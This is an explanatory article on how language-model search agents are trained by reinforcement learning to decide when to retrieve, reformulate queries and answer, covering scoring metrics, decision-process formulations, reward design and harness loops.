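# How language-model search agents learn through reinforcement learning when to retrieve, reformulate and answer

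## What is a search agent, and what must it decide?

A search agent is a language model that can call a search tool several times before it answers a question. At each step, the model chooses whether to reason, send a query, open a page or give its final answer. Since 2025, developers have mostly trained such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a question, a program scores the attempt, and training updates the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score often depends only on whether the final answer is right.

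Without a search tool, a language model has only its parametric knowledge, meaning what it can recall from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. This knowledge includes nothing more recent than the training text and is sparser for obscure subjects. Its errors are also hard to notice, because the model writes false answers as fluently as true ones. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A retriever, a program that ranks passages by how well they fit a query, picks a few from a corpus (a fixed collection of documents), and the model answers with those passages in its prompt. Older retrievers such as BM25 compare words, while newer ones such as E5 turn the query and passages into lists of numbers and compare those. Standard RAG retrieves once, using the user's question as the query.

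That works when one passage holds the answer. It tends to fail on multi-hop questions, which need two or more linked facts, usually from different documents. *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (Khot, Sabharwal and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "In what country was Lost Gravity manufactured?" Lost Gravity is a roller coaster, and its Wikipedia article does not mention where it was built. A reader has to work out that Mack Rides made it, and then look up that company. The passage about the company shares almost no words with the question, so a retriever given only the question is unlikely to rank it highly.

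In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured how well a model answers questions after a single retrieval, as a baseline for their own agent. They used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters. The figures below are the percentages of answers that exactly matched the reference answer.

| Dataset | Type of question | No retrieval | One retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | mostly one fact | 13.4 | 34.9 |
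| TriviaQA | mostly one fact | 40.8 | 58.5 |
| PopQA | mostly one fact | 14.0 | 39.2 |
| HotpotQA | multi-hop | 18.3 | 29.9 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | multi-hop | 25.0 | 23.5 |
| MuSiQue | multi-hop | 3.1 | 5.8 |
| Bamboogle | multi-hop | 12.0 | 20.8 |

On the first three datasets, one retrieval adds between 18 and 25 points. On the multi-hop datasets it adds at most 12, and on 2WikiMultiHopQA it slightly lowers the score. Using a larger model does not fix this. With the 14-billion-parameter version, retrieval lowered the 2WikiMultiHopQA score from 25.3 to 16.0, presumably because irrelevant passages kept the model from using what it would otherwise have recalled.

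Retrieving more than once helps. Khot and colleagues let GPT-3 alternate between writing a sentence of reasoning and retrieving more text. Within a limit of 15 paragraphs, this method found a share of the needed paragraphs that was 11 to 23 percentage points higher than with a single retrieval, depending on the dataset.

### One question, two searches

*CARL* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an agent's work on the question "Where did Ruth Scurr's husband graduate from?" The agent first searched for "Ruth Scurr husband university". The best result was the British historian's Wikipedia page, which named the political theorist John Dunn as her husband but had nothing on his education. The agent then searched for "John Dunn education", concluded that it had found the right John Dunn, and opened his page. The page said he had read history at King's College, Cambridge, and the agent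 gave that as its answer. The model also wrote its own notes between these steps.

The agent first had to decide whether to retrieve at all. A model that remembered enough about British academics could have answered at once and skipped every later step, while a model that didn't would have been guessing. The right choice therefore depends on the model as much as on the question. Researchers call it over-search when an agent searches although its memory suffices, or keeps searching after it has enough evidence, and under-search when it answers without a search it needed. On the IIRC dataset, Khot and colleagues' method retrieved far more of the relevant paragraphs (a gain of 21 points), but GPT-3's answers did not improve. GPT-3 scored about as well with no retriever, so its training data probably included the facts.

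The agent must next decide how to word the query. The first query was little more than a shortened version of the question. The second, "John Dunn education", could only be written after the first search had returned the name. Because people share names, a poor query can bring back the wrong John Dunn. An agent has to notice when a result is empty or irrelevant and rewrite the query, a step known as reformulation.

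The agent must also judge when to answer. After the second search, it knew who the husband was but not where he had studied. Cambridge would have been a plausible guess because Scurr teaches there, but the agent opened one more page instead. The search engine does not indicate when the evidence is sufficient, and the agent cannot take back an answer because answering is a terminal action, meaning that it ends the attempt.

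In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible next action a probability, given everything so far. In a search agent, the language model itself is the policy. An observation is the text that comes back after an action, here a list of search results or the contents of Dunn's page. A turn is one action and its observation. A trajectory, or rollout, is the complete attempt, from the prompt to the final answer or the end of the budget. A reward is a number that scores behaviour. An outcome reward scores only the final answer, whereas a process reward scores an intermediate step, such as a query that turned up the right page. Under an outcome reward, the whole Scurr trajectory gets a single number, which doesn't show that the second query was the one that mattered.

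### Scoring an answer

The two most common scores in the literature both compare strings of words. Exact match, or EM, is 1 if the answer equals a reference answer after normalisation and 0 otherwise. Normalisation usually means lower-casing the text and deleting punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". If the reference is "King's College, Cambridge", the answer "king's college Cambridge" scores 1 because both become "kings college cambridge", while the answer "King's College" scores 0.

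F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision *P* is the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference, recall *R* is the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer, and

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Both words of the answer "King's College" occur in the reference, so *P* = 1. Two of the reference's three words occur in the answer, so *R* = 2/3, and F1 = (2 × 1 × 2/3) / (1 + 2/3) = 0.8, which seems fair. However, F1 gives the same score, 0.67, to the wrong answer "Trinity College, Cambridge" (*P* = *R* = 2/3) and to the correct sentence "He graduated from King's College, Cambridge" (*P* = 1/2, *R* = 1).

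EM can also mark correct answers wrong. In *ReAct*, an early study of prompted agents, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) examined a sample of their agent's answers that EM had marked wrong on HotpotQA, and found that 29% were right but did not match the label. Some researchers therefore add a second language model to judge whether the agent's answer and the label mean the same thing. One agent that Shen and colleagues trained scored 69.7 by F1 and 79.9 by the judge on TriviaQA, but 56.2 by F1 and 53.5 by the judge on PopQA. Scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the metric is the same.

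### The usual test bed

The seven datasets in the table above have become a common test for trained search agents. Jin et al. and Shen et al. both use all seven, with a 2018 copy of Wikipedia as the corpus and E5 as the retriever. *Search-R1* retrieves three passages per query, which worked better in its experiments than one or five. The training questions come only from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, so the other five datasets test whether the learned search behaviour carries over to other kinds of questions. A local copy of Wikipedia costs little to query and returns the same passages each time a query is repeated, which suits reinforcement learning because it needs a very large number of attempts.

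Answers are short (a name, a date, a place) because EM and F1 can't sensibly score longer ones. A high score therefore doesn't show that an agent can weigh conflicting sources or write a report.

The corpus and its labels are also frozen, so an agent is never penalised for trusting an outdated page and may be penalised for finding a current one. In the running example, Scurr and Dunn divorced in 2013, and in 2021 Scurr married the journalist Peter Stothard, who studied at Trinity College, Oxford. An agent with access to today's web could defensibly answer "Trinity College, Oxford", but it would score an EM of 0 and an F1 of 0.33 against the reference above. Even the 2018 Wikipedia page that the agent read described the marriage to Dunn in the past tense. Yao and colleagues also found outdated labels in HotpotQA.

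Nearly every question in this test bed has an answer. Khot and colleagues, for instance, kept only the answerable questions of MuSiQue and IIRC. An agent can also abstain, which means ending the trajectory by saying that it does not know. Under EM an abstention scores 0, the same as a wrong answer, so on this test bed a guess never scores lower than an abstention and sometimes scores higher.

### From fixed retrieval to reinforcement learning

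In standard RAG the program makes all three decisions. It always retrieves, uses the question as the query, and asks for the answer straight afterwards. Prompted agents leave some of this to the model. In IRCoT, built by Khot and colleagues, the program still retrieves after every sentence of reasoning, but the model's latest sentence serves as the query, and the loop ends when the model writes "answer is" or after eight steps. ReAct gave the model more control. Yao and colleagues wrote six example trajectories by hand, put them in the prompt of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, and let it choose freely between searching for a page, looking up a phrase on it and finishing. On Fever, a fact-checking dataset, ReAct scored 60.9 against 56.3 for the same model reasoning from memory, but on HotpotQA it did worse, with an EM of 27.4 against 29.4. Searches that returned nothing useful accounted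 for 23% of its HotpotQA failures, and reasoning errors for another 47%, including loops in which the model repeated the same thought and action. The search tool was partly responsible, because it was deliberately crude and returned only the first five sentences of a page. Examples in a prompt are also a fragile way to teach a policy. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traced ReAct's success on simulated household tasks to the close similarity between the examples and the test problems, and found that changes as small as swapping in synonyms could disrupt it. Those were planning tasks, so the result applies to search only by analogy.

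Supervised training can teach a model when to retrieve. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, had a model insert trial tool calls into ordinary text, ran them, and kept a call only if its result made the following words easier to predict. After fine-tuning on these calls, the model tended to answer unaided when it was more likely to be right. On a test of missing facts, it called a tool for 40.3% of the items and scored 44.3 on the rest, compared with 34.9 on all items with tools switched off. It still called tools too rarely, since its overall score rose from 47.8 to 53.5 when the researchers pushed it to call one on 98.1% of the items. It could also make only one call per input and could not rewrite a failed query. Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-RAG*, trained a model to output a marker before each sentence indicating whether to retrieve. The query followed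 mechanically from the prompt and the preceding text, so this model did not learn to reformulate queries either.

A shortage of demonstrations held this line of work back. A full search trajectory contains reasoning, queries and a stopping point, and people take a long time to write one. WebGPT, an OpenAI system from 2021, relied on human annotations of browsing. Yao and colleagues judged hand annotation too hard to scale, so they fine-tuned smaller models on 3,000 trajectories that ReAct had generated and that ended in correct answers. Asai and colleagues used GPT-4 to generate their labels, between 4,000 and 20,000 for each type of marker. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search*, call this the supervision bottleneck, and add that a model that imitates stored trajectories cannot adjust its searching when a task or a tool behaves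 in an unfamiliar way.

Another difficulty would remain even with more money. Each model has its own search boundary, the line between questions it can answer from memory and questions it must search to answer. GPT-4's judgement that a search would help is not based on what a seven-billion-parameter student can recall. Schick and colleagues made a similar point about human annotators, noting that what they find useful may not be useful to the model.

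*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes how reinforcement learning uses a reward function in place of examples of good behaviour. For a search agent, the reward can come from a string comparison between the model's answer to a question and a reference answer, and the seven datasets already supply everything this requires. The model's own attempts show where its memory fails. However, such a reward gives the model very little information, and when Jin and colleagues began their work it was unclear whether scoring only the final answer could teach a model to search sensibly.

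## How is search written down as a decision problem?

Before training a search agent by reinforcement learning, researchers have to specify what the agent sees, what it may do at each step and what earns a reward. They usually do this with a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule *P*(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) that gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward function *R*(sₜ, aₜ). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so an agent that knows the current state can ignore how it got there. Training looks for the policy π with the highest expected total reward,

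*J*(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ *R*(sₜ, aₜ)].

Here γ is the discount factor, a number no larger than 1. A value below 1 shrinks a reward with each step the agent takes to reach it.

### The question and its history as the state

Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Supervising the search process produces reliable and generalizable information-seeking agents*, give a compact version for search as part of RAG-Gym, their training framework. The state at step *t* is

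sₜ = (Q, Hₜ), with Hₜ = {(q₁, D₁), …, (qₜ₋₁, Dₜ₋₁)},

where Q is the question, each q is an earlier query and each D is the set of documents that the query returned. The history H₁ is empty. The agent can take a query action or an answer action. After a query, the program retrieves 32 documents and appends them to the history together with the query. Queries earn 0, and an answer, the terminal action, earns its EM, F1 or accuracy, depending on the dataset.

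In this notation, the question about Ruth Scurr's husband starts at s₁. The first search adds the documents that name John Dunn, which gives s₂, and the search for his education gives s₃. If the agent then answers "King's College, Cambridge", it receives a reward of 1. The agent chooses from the same set of actions at each step, and that choice covers whether to retrieve, how to word a query and when to answer. The agent in the original example also opened Dunn's page, but RAG-Gym has no action for opening a page.

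### What the agent cannot see

The result of a query depends on the whole corpus, but the agent has read only a few passages. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) suits this problem because it separates the environment's state from what the agent observes. *Adaptive Information Seeking for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Zhu, Pang and colleagues, 2021) uses a POMDP for a system called AISO. In AISO, the hidden state records which passages the agent has already uncovered in each list of results, and each observation is a single passage.

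In theory, an agent in a POMDP should keep a belief, meaning a probability for every state the environment might be in. This is impractical for text. *SeekerGym* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which an agent is given a document's abstract and must find the rest of its passages. Its Wikipedia articles average 46 passages. A belief about which of 46 passages the agent has found would need about 70 trillion probabilities, before accounting for what the missing passages might contain.

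The agent's history of queries and observations replaces this belief. The agent receives nothing else after the question, so the history contains all the evidence it could use to form a belief. A sufficiently complete history is also a Markov state, because it determines the probability of each observation after the next query. This explains why Xiong and colleagues model search as an MDP over histories, while Zhang and colleagues model a very similar agent as a POMDP over the underlying world.

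In practice, agents often work from less than the full history. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave GPT-3 a text-based web browser and started every step with a fresh prompt, so a written summary was the model's only memory of earlier steps. AISO keeps the latest passage and those it has classified as useful, but drops rejected passages and the list of its past actions.

Search agents can do better when the state leaves out part of the search history. Kim, Lee and colleagues compared the raw record of queries and results with a version that kept only the retrieved passages, each listed once. Qwen3-235B found 27.5% of the passages in the Wikipedia articles with the raw record and 41.0% with the shorter version. All six models they tested improved. The raw record contains at least as much information, so the models presumably have trouble using long, repetitive text. How designers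 write down the state therefore affects results even when the formal problem stays the same.

### What an agent may do

Narasimhan, Yala and Barzilay (2016), in *Improving Information Extraction by Acquiring External Evidence with Reinforcement Learning*, trained an early agent to fill in a database of mass shootings from news articles. When an article was hard to interpret, the agent looked for other reports of the same event. At each step it chose what to do with the values extracted from the latest report and which query template to use next, such as the headline plus "injured", "wounded" or "victim". It could not write its own queries. The reward was the change in accuracy, minus 0.001 per step. The agent named the right city in 65.6% of cases, compared with 54.0% for a version that only chose between values and 44.4% for one that only chose queries.

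Later agents write their own queries, and some can also take other actions. The agent in *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) can search, open a page and find a keyword on it. In *Learning to Program Retrievals* (Kim, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), the model writes a short Python program as its action. The program can combine five basic operations, and only what it prints enters the model's prompt.

| Agent | Actions | How it learned to use them |
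|---|---|---|
| Narasimhan and colleagues, 2016 | Accept one extracted value, accept all, reject all or stop; pick the next query template | Reinforcement learning with a penalty per step |
| AISO, Zhu and colleagues, 2021 | Keyword search, dense search, follow a hyperlink, answer | Imitation of an oracle |
| WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues, 2021 | Search, click a link, find text, quote, scroll, return to the top, go back, end with or without an answer | About 6,000 human demonstrations, with further training on human preferences |
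| Search-R1, Jin and colleagues, 2025 | Write a query, answer | Reinforcement learning on EM |
| *Chaining the Evidence*, January 2026 | Search, open a page, find a keyword, answer | Reinforcement learning |
| Kim, Xiao and colleagues, October 2026 | Write a program that combines keyword retrieval, dense retrieval, merging, removal of duplicates and reranking; answer | Reinforcement learning, plus fine-tuning on edited programs |

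Search-R1 combines several decisions into a single search action. Its designers fixed the retriever and the number of passages it returns, so an agent shown three results cannot request the fourth and has to write another query instead. *A Sequential Decision Framework for Evaluating LLM-Guided Search* (Huo, Parry and colleagues, 2026) separates these decisions. In this framework, an agent either reads the next unseen document on an existing list or creates a new list, for instance with a new query, and each document read counts as one unit of effort. AISO already allowed something similar, since repeating a search returned the next passage on the list.

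Kim, Xiao and colleagues measured how much a richer set of actions helps. They trained two sizes of Qwen3 and averaged EM, in per cent, over the usual seven test datasets.

| Actions available | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Dense retrieval | 47.3 | 48.5 |
| Dense and keyword retrieval | 47.8 | 49.1 |
| All five operations | 48.7 | 52.2 |
| All five, with program mutation (explained below) | 51.5 | 53.1 |

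A second retriever added little, but the full set helped the larger model by about three points and the smaller one by about one. Part of this gain may come from the reranker, itself a four-billion-parameter model, rather than from the agent's ability to choose. None of the four settings tests this by applying the reranker to every search. Programs also shorten trajectories. On GlobalQA, whose questions require counting or sorting many documents, the programming agents needed 1.00 to 1.27 search turns per question, compared with about 2.2 for Search-R1.

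The drawback is that exploration becomes harder, since reinforcement learning can only reinforce actions that the agent tries. Kim, Xiao and colleagues' rules for varying a program with one query allow three ways of retrieving, five lengths for the list of candidates and five settings for reranking, which makes up to 75 structures. Over three turns, there can be more than 400,000 combinations, even if the wording of the queries never changes, but training samples only five attempts per question.

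Exploration went wrong for the smaller model. The 4B model stopped using reranking almost immediately, too early for training to reinforce it. The 8B model tried reranking, dropped it for a while, and eventually used it in nearly all attempts. The training questions also affected which tools the model used. In another pair of runs, a 4B model trained only on Natural Questions settled on dense retrieval, but adding HotpotQA to the training data made keyword retrieval and reranking nearly universal, even on Natural Questions.

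The researchers address this with program mutation, which takes the last program from a failed attempt, keeps its queries, changes the structure around them and runs the variants. They then fine-tune the model on the variants that retrieve enough evidence. This added 2.8 points for the 4B model and 0.9 for the 8B model, which suggests that the smaller model was capable of using the operations but had not learned how.

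Earlier designers limited exploration in other ways. Any text can be a query, so Zhu and colleagues had separate generators propose one query or answer for each of AISO's four functions. This left the policy with four options per step. They also avoided reinforcement learning because they thought a good reward function would be hard to specify. Nakano and colleagues needed their demonstrations because GPT-3 did not know the format of the browser commands. Search-R1 has two actions, which are simple enough that a short instruction in the prompt was enough to begin training.

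### Tokens and turns

A language model does not produce a query in one piece. It writes tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole turn *a*, made up of tokens a¹ to aⁿ, is the product

π(a | s) = π(a¹ | s) × π(a² | s, a¹) × … × π(aⁿ | s, a¹, …, aⁿ⁻¹).

Suppose that, after the first search, the model gives "John" a probability of 0.6 as the first word of its query, then "Dunn" 0.9, "education" 0.5, and the marker that closes the query 0.8. The query "John Dunn education" then has a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.216. The closing marker's probability is included because the model could have continued the query instead, for instance with "Cambridge". Training that makes any of these tokens more likely also makes the whole query more likely.

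Researchers can define an action as one token or as a whole turn, and *SeeUPO* (2026) sets out both versions. At the token level, the state is all the text so far and the action is the next token. At the turn level, the action is the model's complete response, and the environment reacts to it. If a task needs only one response, the turn-level problem reduces to a single choice.

Both versions give a query the same probability, but they divide the trajectory into different steps. *Turn-PPO* (2025) points out that token-level steps are very uneven, because the state grows by one token that the model chose within a response but by a whole block of retrieved text between responses. This adds noise when a second model, called a critic, learns how much reward to expect from each state. *Let It Flow* (2025) objects to token-level actions because most tokens have no effect outside the model, and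 groups them into larger chunks of interaction. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps individual tokens as actions but assigns the reward for a turn to the token that ends it and 0 to the turn's other tokens.

### Does reasoning count as an action?

Papers differ in how they treat the reasoning that an agent writes between searches. Zhang and colleagues include free text in the set of actions, but separate it from tool calls because free text does not change the environment. *Chaining the Evidence* lists a thought, an action and an observation for each cycle. Shen and colleagues count the agent's notes on its results as "read" actions. Xiong and colleagues mention past reasoning in their general description of the state, but leave it out of the formal definition given above.

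In token-level training, reasoning tokens count as actions because training changes their probabilities in the same way as those of query tokens. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) notes that GRPO, a common training algorithm, gives every token in a trajectory the same credit, although only the tool call affects the environment.

It is less obvious why reasoning should earn any reward. In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) analysed an MDP with added "thought actions" that change neither the outside world nor the reward. They proved that an optimal policy never takes these actions, because thinking *k* times before acting discounts the later reward by a factor of γᵏ.

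An imperfect policy can still benefit from thinking. In Hanna and Corrado's example, an agent must walk along a row of ten cells to a goal. At first, its thought state determines whether it walks towards the goal or away from it. After one round of policy improvement, the agent switches to the better thought state and then walks to the goal. After ten rounds, it walks to the goal without switching first. Thinking therefore helps only if the policy already acts better afterwards, so the starting model matters.

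The proof also needs γ to be below 1. Kim, Xiao and colleagues set γ to 1, as is common for search agents, so the formula does not penalize reasoning, but reasoning can still displace searching. When they trained Search-R1 with Qwen3's long-reasoning mode on, the model searched less and reasoned more, and the 8B version's average EM was 47.8, compared with 49.4 with the mode off. Doubling the space for reasoning did not help, because the model filled the extra space with more reasoning.

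### When is another search worth its cost?

Suppose that a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and each search costs *c*. Let pₜ be the chance that the agent would answer correctly after *t* searches. Answering now is worth pₜ on average. Searching once more and then answering is worth E[pₜ₊₁] − *c*, where E averages over what the search might return. The agent should therefore search again if

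E[pₜ₊₁] − pₜ > *c*.

In words, the expected gain in the chance of a correct answer must exceed the cost of the search.

*When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (2026) provides realistic values for *p*. It reports EM on 200 questions for a Search-R1 agent that had to answer after a fixed number of searches. The table adds an assumed penalty of 0.05 per search, so twenty searches cancel out the reward for one correct answer.

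| Searches | Chance of a correct answer | Gain from the last search | Value if *c* = 0.05 | Value if *c* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.185 | | 0.185 | 0.185 |
| 1 | 0.340 | 0.155 | 0.290 | 0.340 |
| 2 | 0.430 | 0.090 | 0.330 | 0.430 |
| 3 | 0.460 | 0.030 | 0.310 | 0.460 |

With a penalty of 0.05 per search, the first two searches are worthwhile but the third is not, because it gains only 0.03. These figures are averages over many questions, so an agent still has to estimate the chance that another search will help with its current question. It can base this estimate partly on its failed searches. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) analyses an agent that can either search or ask a person for help, and proves that the agent only needs to count its failed searches. After a certain number of failures, another search is no longer worth the penalty.

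The rule above looks only one search ahead, which is not always enough. *Bayesian Sequential Search with Censored Observations* (2026) proves that looking one step ahead is optimal in "monotone" problems, where a search that is not worthwhile now can never become worthwhile later. Multi-hop questions often violate this condition. Suppose the agent has a 0.10 chance of guessing where Scurr's husband studied. Learning his name raises this to only 0.12, but a second search, which needs the name, raises it to 0.90. At *c* = 0.05 the one-step rule rejects the first search and settles for 0.10. Two searches are worth 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. The full rule compares answering now with the best plan that begins with a search:

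V(h) = max{p(h), E[V(h′)] − *c*},

where *h* is the current history, *h′* is the history after one more search, and V is the value of acting optimally from then on.

Park, Cho and Lee (2025) build a controller on this idea in *Stop-RAG*. It chooses whether to stop or continue by comparing the score for stopping now with an estimate of the best score from stopping later. They argue that an agent that judges only its current answer may keep searching after it has all the evidence, because irrelevant documents make the answer look weak, or may stop at an early, confident answer that another search would improve.

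When the cost is zero, as in the last column of the table, every additional search raises the value, and a fourth would raise it to 0.470. If searches really have no cost, an agent should make any search that helps at all. But there is no longer a penalty for a search that does not help. Suppose the agent has read Dunn's page and has a 0.95 chance of answering correctly, and that searching for the same page again leaves this chance unchanged. At *c* = 0.05, answering now is worth 0.95 and searching first is worth 0.90. At *c* = 0 both are worth 0.95, so an agent maximising its expected reward has no reason to prefer either.

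In Search-R1, Jin and colleagues reward only the exact match (EM) of the final answer, and their prompt sets no limit on the number of searches. The number of actions is capped, but otherwise a needless search can lower the reward only if the extra passages lead the model to a wrong answer. Park and colleagues' controller also does not penalize searches or discount later rewards, so stopping early is better only when further retrieval would make the answer worse.

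Even a very small penalty per step would break the tie. Narasimhan and colleagues' agent took an average of 9.4 steps per article, and its penalties added up to less than 0.01, compared with a reward of 1 for each value it corrected. A discount factor below 1 would also favour answering sooner. Kim, Lee and colleagues mention this option for *SeekerGym*, but use γ = 1 in all their experiments.

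## What passes between the model and its environment?

A language model can only write text, so a program called the harness reads that text, runs any search it contains and adds the results to the model's context. The harness also enforces limits, such as a maximum number of turns. Tang, Liu and Griggs (2025), in *Training a Multi-Turn Search Agent with SkyRL*, write the whole environment as a single function that takes the model's latest action and returns an observation, a reward and a flag that shows whether the attempt is over.

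### The loop in Search-R1

Jin and colleagues describe their loop in a short algorithm. The prompt tells the model to put its reasoning, its queries and its final answer between pairs of tags, which mark where each one begins and ends. The harness then works as follows:

1. It starts with the question, an empty record and an action count of 0.
2. The model writes one token at a time until it produces a closing search tag, a closing answer tag or the token that ends its output. The harness adds this text to the record.
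3. If the new text contains a search, the harness extracts the query, sends it to the retriever and adds the passages to the record between information tags.
4. If the text contains an answer instead, the attempt ends.
5. If it contains neither, the harness adds the sentence "My action is not correct. Let me rethink."
6. After a search or a failed action, the harness adds 1 to the count. It returns to step 2 if the count is still below the budget, and otherwise ends the attempt.

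In the main experiments, the limit is four actions. Each model response and each set of retrieved passages can be up to 500 tokens long.

The question about Ruth Scurr's husband would produce a record like the one below. Square brackets stand for the tags, and italics mark what the harness inserted. The queries and quoted passages come from Shen and colleagues, but the reasoning is made up. Search-R1 cannot open pages, so the example assumes the second search returns the right passage from Dunn's page.

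> [think] I need to find out who Ruth Scurr's husband is. [/think] [search] Ruth Scurr husband university [/search] *[information] … she was married to the political theorist John Dunn … [/information]* [think] Now I need to know where John Dunn studied. [/think] [search] John Dunn education [/search] *[information] … He read history at King's College, Cambridge … [/information]* [think] That answers the question. [/think] [answer] King's College, Cambridge [/answer]

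At each turn the model receives everything written so far and continues it. The harness records which tokens it inserted so that training can exclude them from the loss (loss masking).

### When an action fails

An action is malformed if, for example, the model stops after its reasoning without giving a query or an answer. The environment then returns a request to rethink, written in the first person as if the model had noticed the mistake itself. The model gets another turn, but the failed action still counts towards the budget. A log in *search r1 does the model actually learn to search* (2026), a blog post about retraining Search-R1, contains a longer message that also explains how to use the search tags.

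The algorithm has no special step for an empty result. The harness inserts an empty pair of information tags, and the search uses up an action. Empty results are rare on the usual test bed, because a dense retriever ranks every passage and returns the top three even if all are irrelevant. They are more likely with keyword search or a live website. The blog post reports an extreme case in which models were trained with a search tool that always returned nothing. One three-billion-parameter model went from about 1.1 searches per question to about 3.2, since the reward did not penalise useless searches.

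If the budget runs out before the model answers, the published algorithm returns the unfinished text, which scores 0. The code that Jin and colleagues released instead lets the model write one more response after the last turn, with the search tool switched off, so an agent that has used all four turns to search can still answer.

Search-R1 rewards only the final answer, so an agent that recovers from a malformed action loses no reward. A follow-up study, *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), added a format reward with a weight λ. A correct answer earns 1 if the whole trajectory follows the format and 1 − λ if it does not. A wrong answer earns λ if the trajectory follows the format and 0 if it does not. The format checker rejects any text outside the tags, so it would normally reject a trajectory that contains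 the request to rethink. It also rejects unfinished trajectories. The table uses λ = 0.4, the study's value for seven-billion-parameter models.

| Outcome | EM only | With format reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, no malformed action | 1 | 1 |
| Correct answer after an empty result | 1 | 1 |
| Correct answer after a malformed action | 1 | 0.6 |
| Wrong answer, no malformed action | 0 | 0.4 |
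| Wrong answer after a malformed action | 0 | 0 |
| No answer when the budget runs out | 0 | 0 |

The format reward raised average EM in eight of Jin and colleagues' twelve comparisons and lowered it in four, although they conclude that it consistently helps. The gains were largest for base models, which have had no training in following instructions. With PPO, for example, the three-billion-parameter base model's average EM rose from 30.3 to 38.9. The instruction-tuned models improved in only three of six comparisons, presumably because they could already follow the format.

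Other developers add a weighted format score to the answer score (Wen, Dong and Dou, 2026, *SmartSearch*) or leave failed attempts out of training. The AgentFly training library's documentation (*agent rollout*) discusses filtering out attempts with "void turns", which contain fragments of code or repeated sentences. Filtering can hinder learning if failures are common. When training models on mathematics, Verma (2026, *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*) excluded attempts that had reached the length limit. Many sound attempts were that long, so this removed most of the batch and learning stalled.

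Scoring also depends on how the harness extracts the answer. The blog post shows logs in which the extracted answer is the word "and", and attributes this to the output of a failing model. The word more likely comes from the harness's own text. The instructions in Search-R1's prompt have "and" between an opening and a closing answer tag, so a program that extracts the text between those tags will return it. In one log, four of these answers come before a fifth, correct one. If the model had written them, the first would have ended the attempt. Four malformed turns, each followed by an error message repeating the instructions, would better explain the log. An answer extractor should therefore search only the text that the model wrote.

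### Function calls and parallel queries

A search tag holds only a query, whereas a structured function call names a tool and gives values for its arguments. The harness can check the name and arguments against a list of permitted tools. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (2026) uses structured calls for a research agent with four tools. Its paper-search tool takes a query and an optional number of results, from 1 to 10. *DR Tulu* (2025) falls between the two formats. It uses one kind of tag for every tool, with the tool's name inside the tag, and labels each returned snippet so that the model can cite it.

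Structured calls suit agents with several tools, but they allow more errors, such as a missing argument or a call to a tool that does not exist. Tags are easier for a small base model to learn.

Harnesses also differ in how they handle a response without a valid action. Search-R1 prompts the model to try again. In *Multi-Turn Rollout* from Twinkle, another training library, a response with no tool call ends the attempt. This lets the model answer in plain text, but a badly written call that the harness fails to recognise may end the attempt by accident.

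Search-R1 pauses the model at the first closing search tag, so the model always receives one result before it writes the next query. Other harnesses accept several calls in one turn and run them in parallel, which works when the searches do not depend on each other. For example, one of Jin and colleagues' test questions was which profession Chris Jericho and Gary Barlow have in common, and an agent could look up both men at once. It could not search for Scurr's husband in parallel, because it has to find his name first.

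If two searches take one second and three seconds, running them in parallel takes three seconds instead of four and saves a turn. But the agent cannot use the first result to improve or cancel the second query. A turn limit also no longer caps the number of searches, so the harness has to count queries separately.

### Growing context and slow searches

Each turn adds the model's response and the retrieved passages to the context. Suppose the prompt has *p* tokens and each turn adds *k*. The input at turn *t* is then *p* + (*t* − 1)*k* tokens long, and the inputs for *T* turns add up to

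*Tp* + *kT*(*T* − 1)/2.

With *p* = 200 and *k* = 600, the fifth input has 2,600 tokens and the first five total 7,000. The twentieth has 11,600 tokens, and the first twenty total 118,000. Most of these tokens are repeated from earlier inputs. Prefix caching stores the model's calculations for that text so that it doesn't have to be processed again.

*Rethinking Agentic Search with PI-SERINI* (Hsu, Yang and Lin, 2026) presents an agent built by prompting existing models. Prefix caching is central to keeping its costs down, and the agent also keeps most search results out of the context. Each search stores up to 1,000 ranked documents but shows excerpts from only five, and the agent uses separate tools to browse further or open a document. As a result, it can miss relevant documents that its searches have found. With GPT-5, the stored lists contained 90.5% of the documents needed to answer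 the questions, but the agent saw excerpts from only 62.7%.

A limit on length can end an attempt before a limit on turns does. Four full turns of Search-R1 take up 4,000 of the 4,096 tokens allowed, which leaves 96 for the prompt and the final answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* allows ten turns but also ends an attempt when the next observation would not fit. In NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.experience.rollouts*, the default limit is 999,999 turns, so in practice only the length limit matters.

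Training runs many attempts at once, 512 per batch in Search-R1. The released code collects one response from every unfinished attempt, runs all the searches and only then starts the next turn. If 511 searches take 0.2 seconds and one takes five, every attempt waits five seconds. One very long response also delays all the other attempts.

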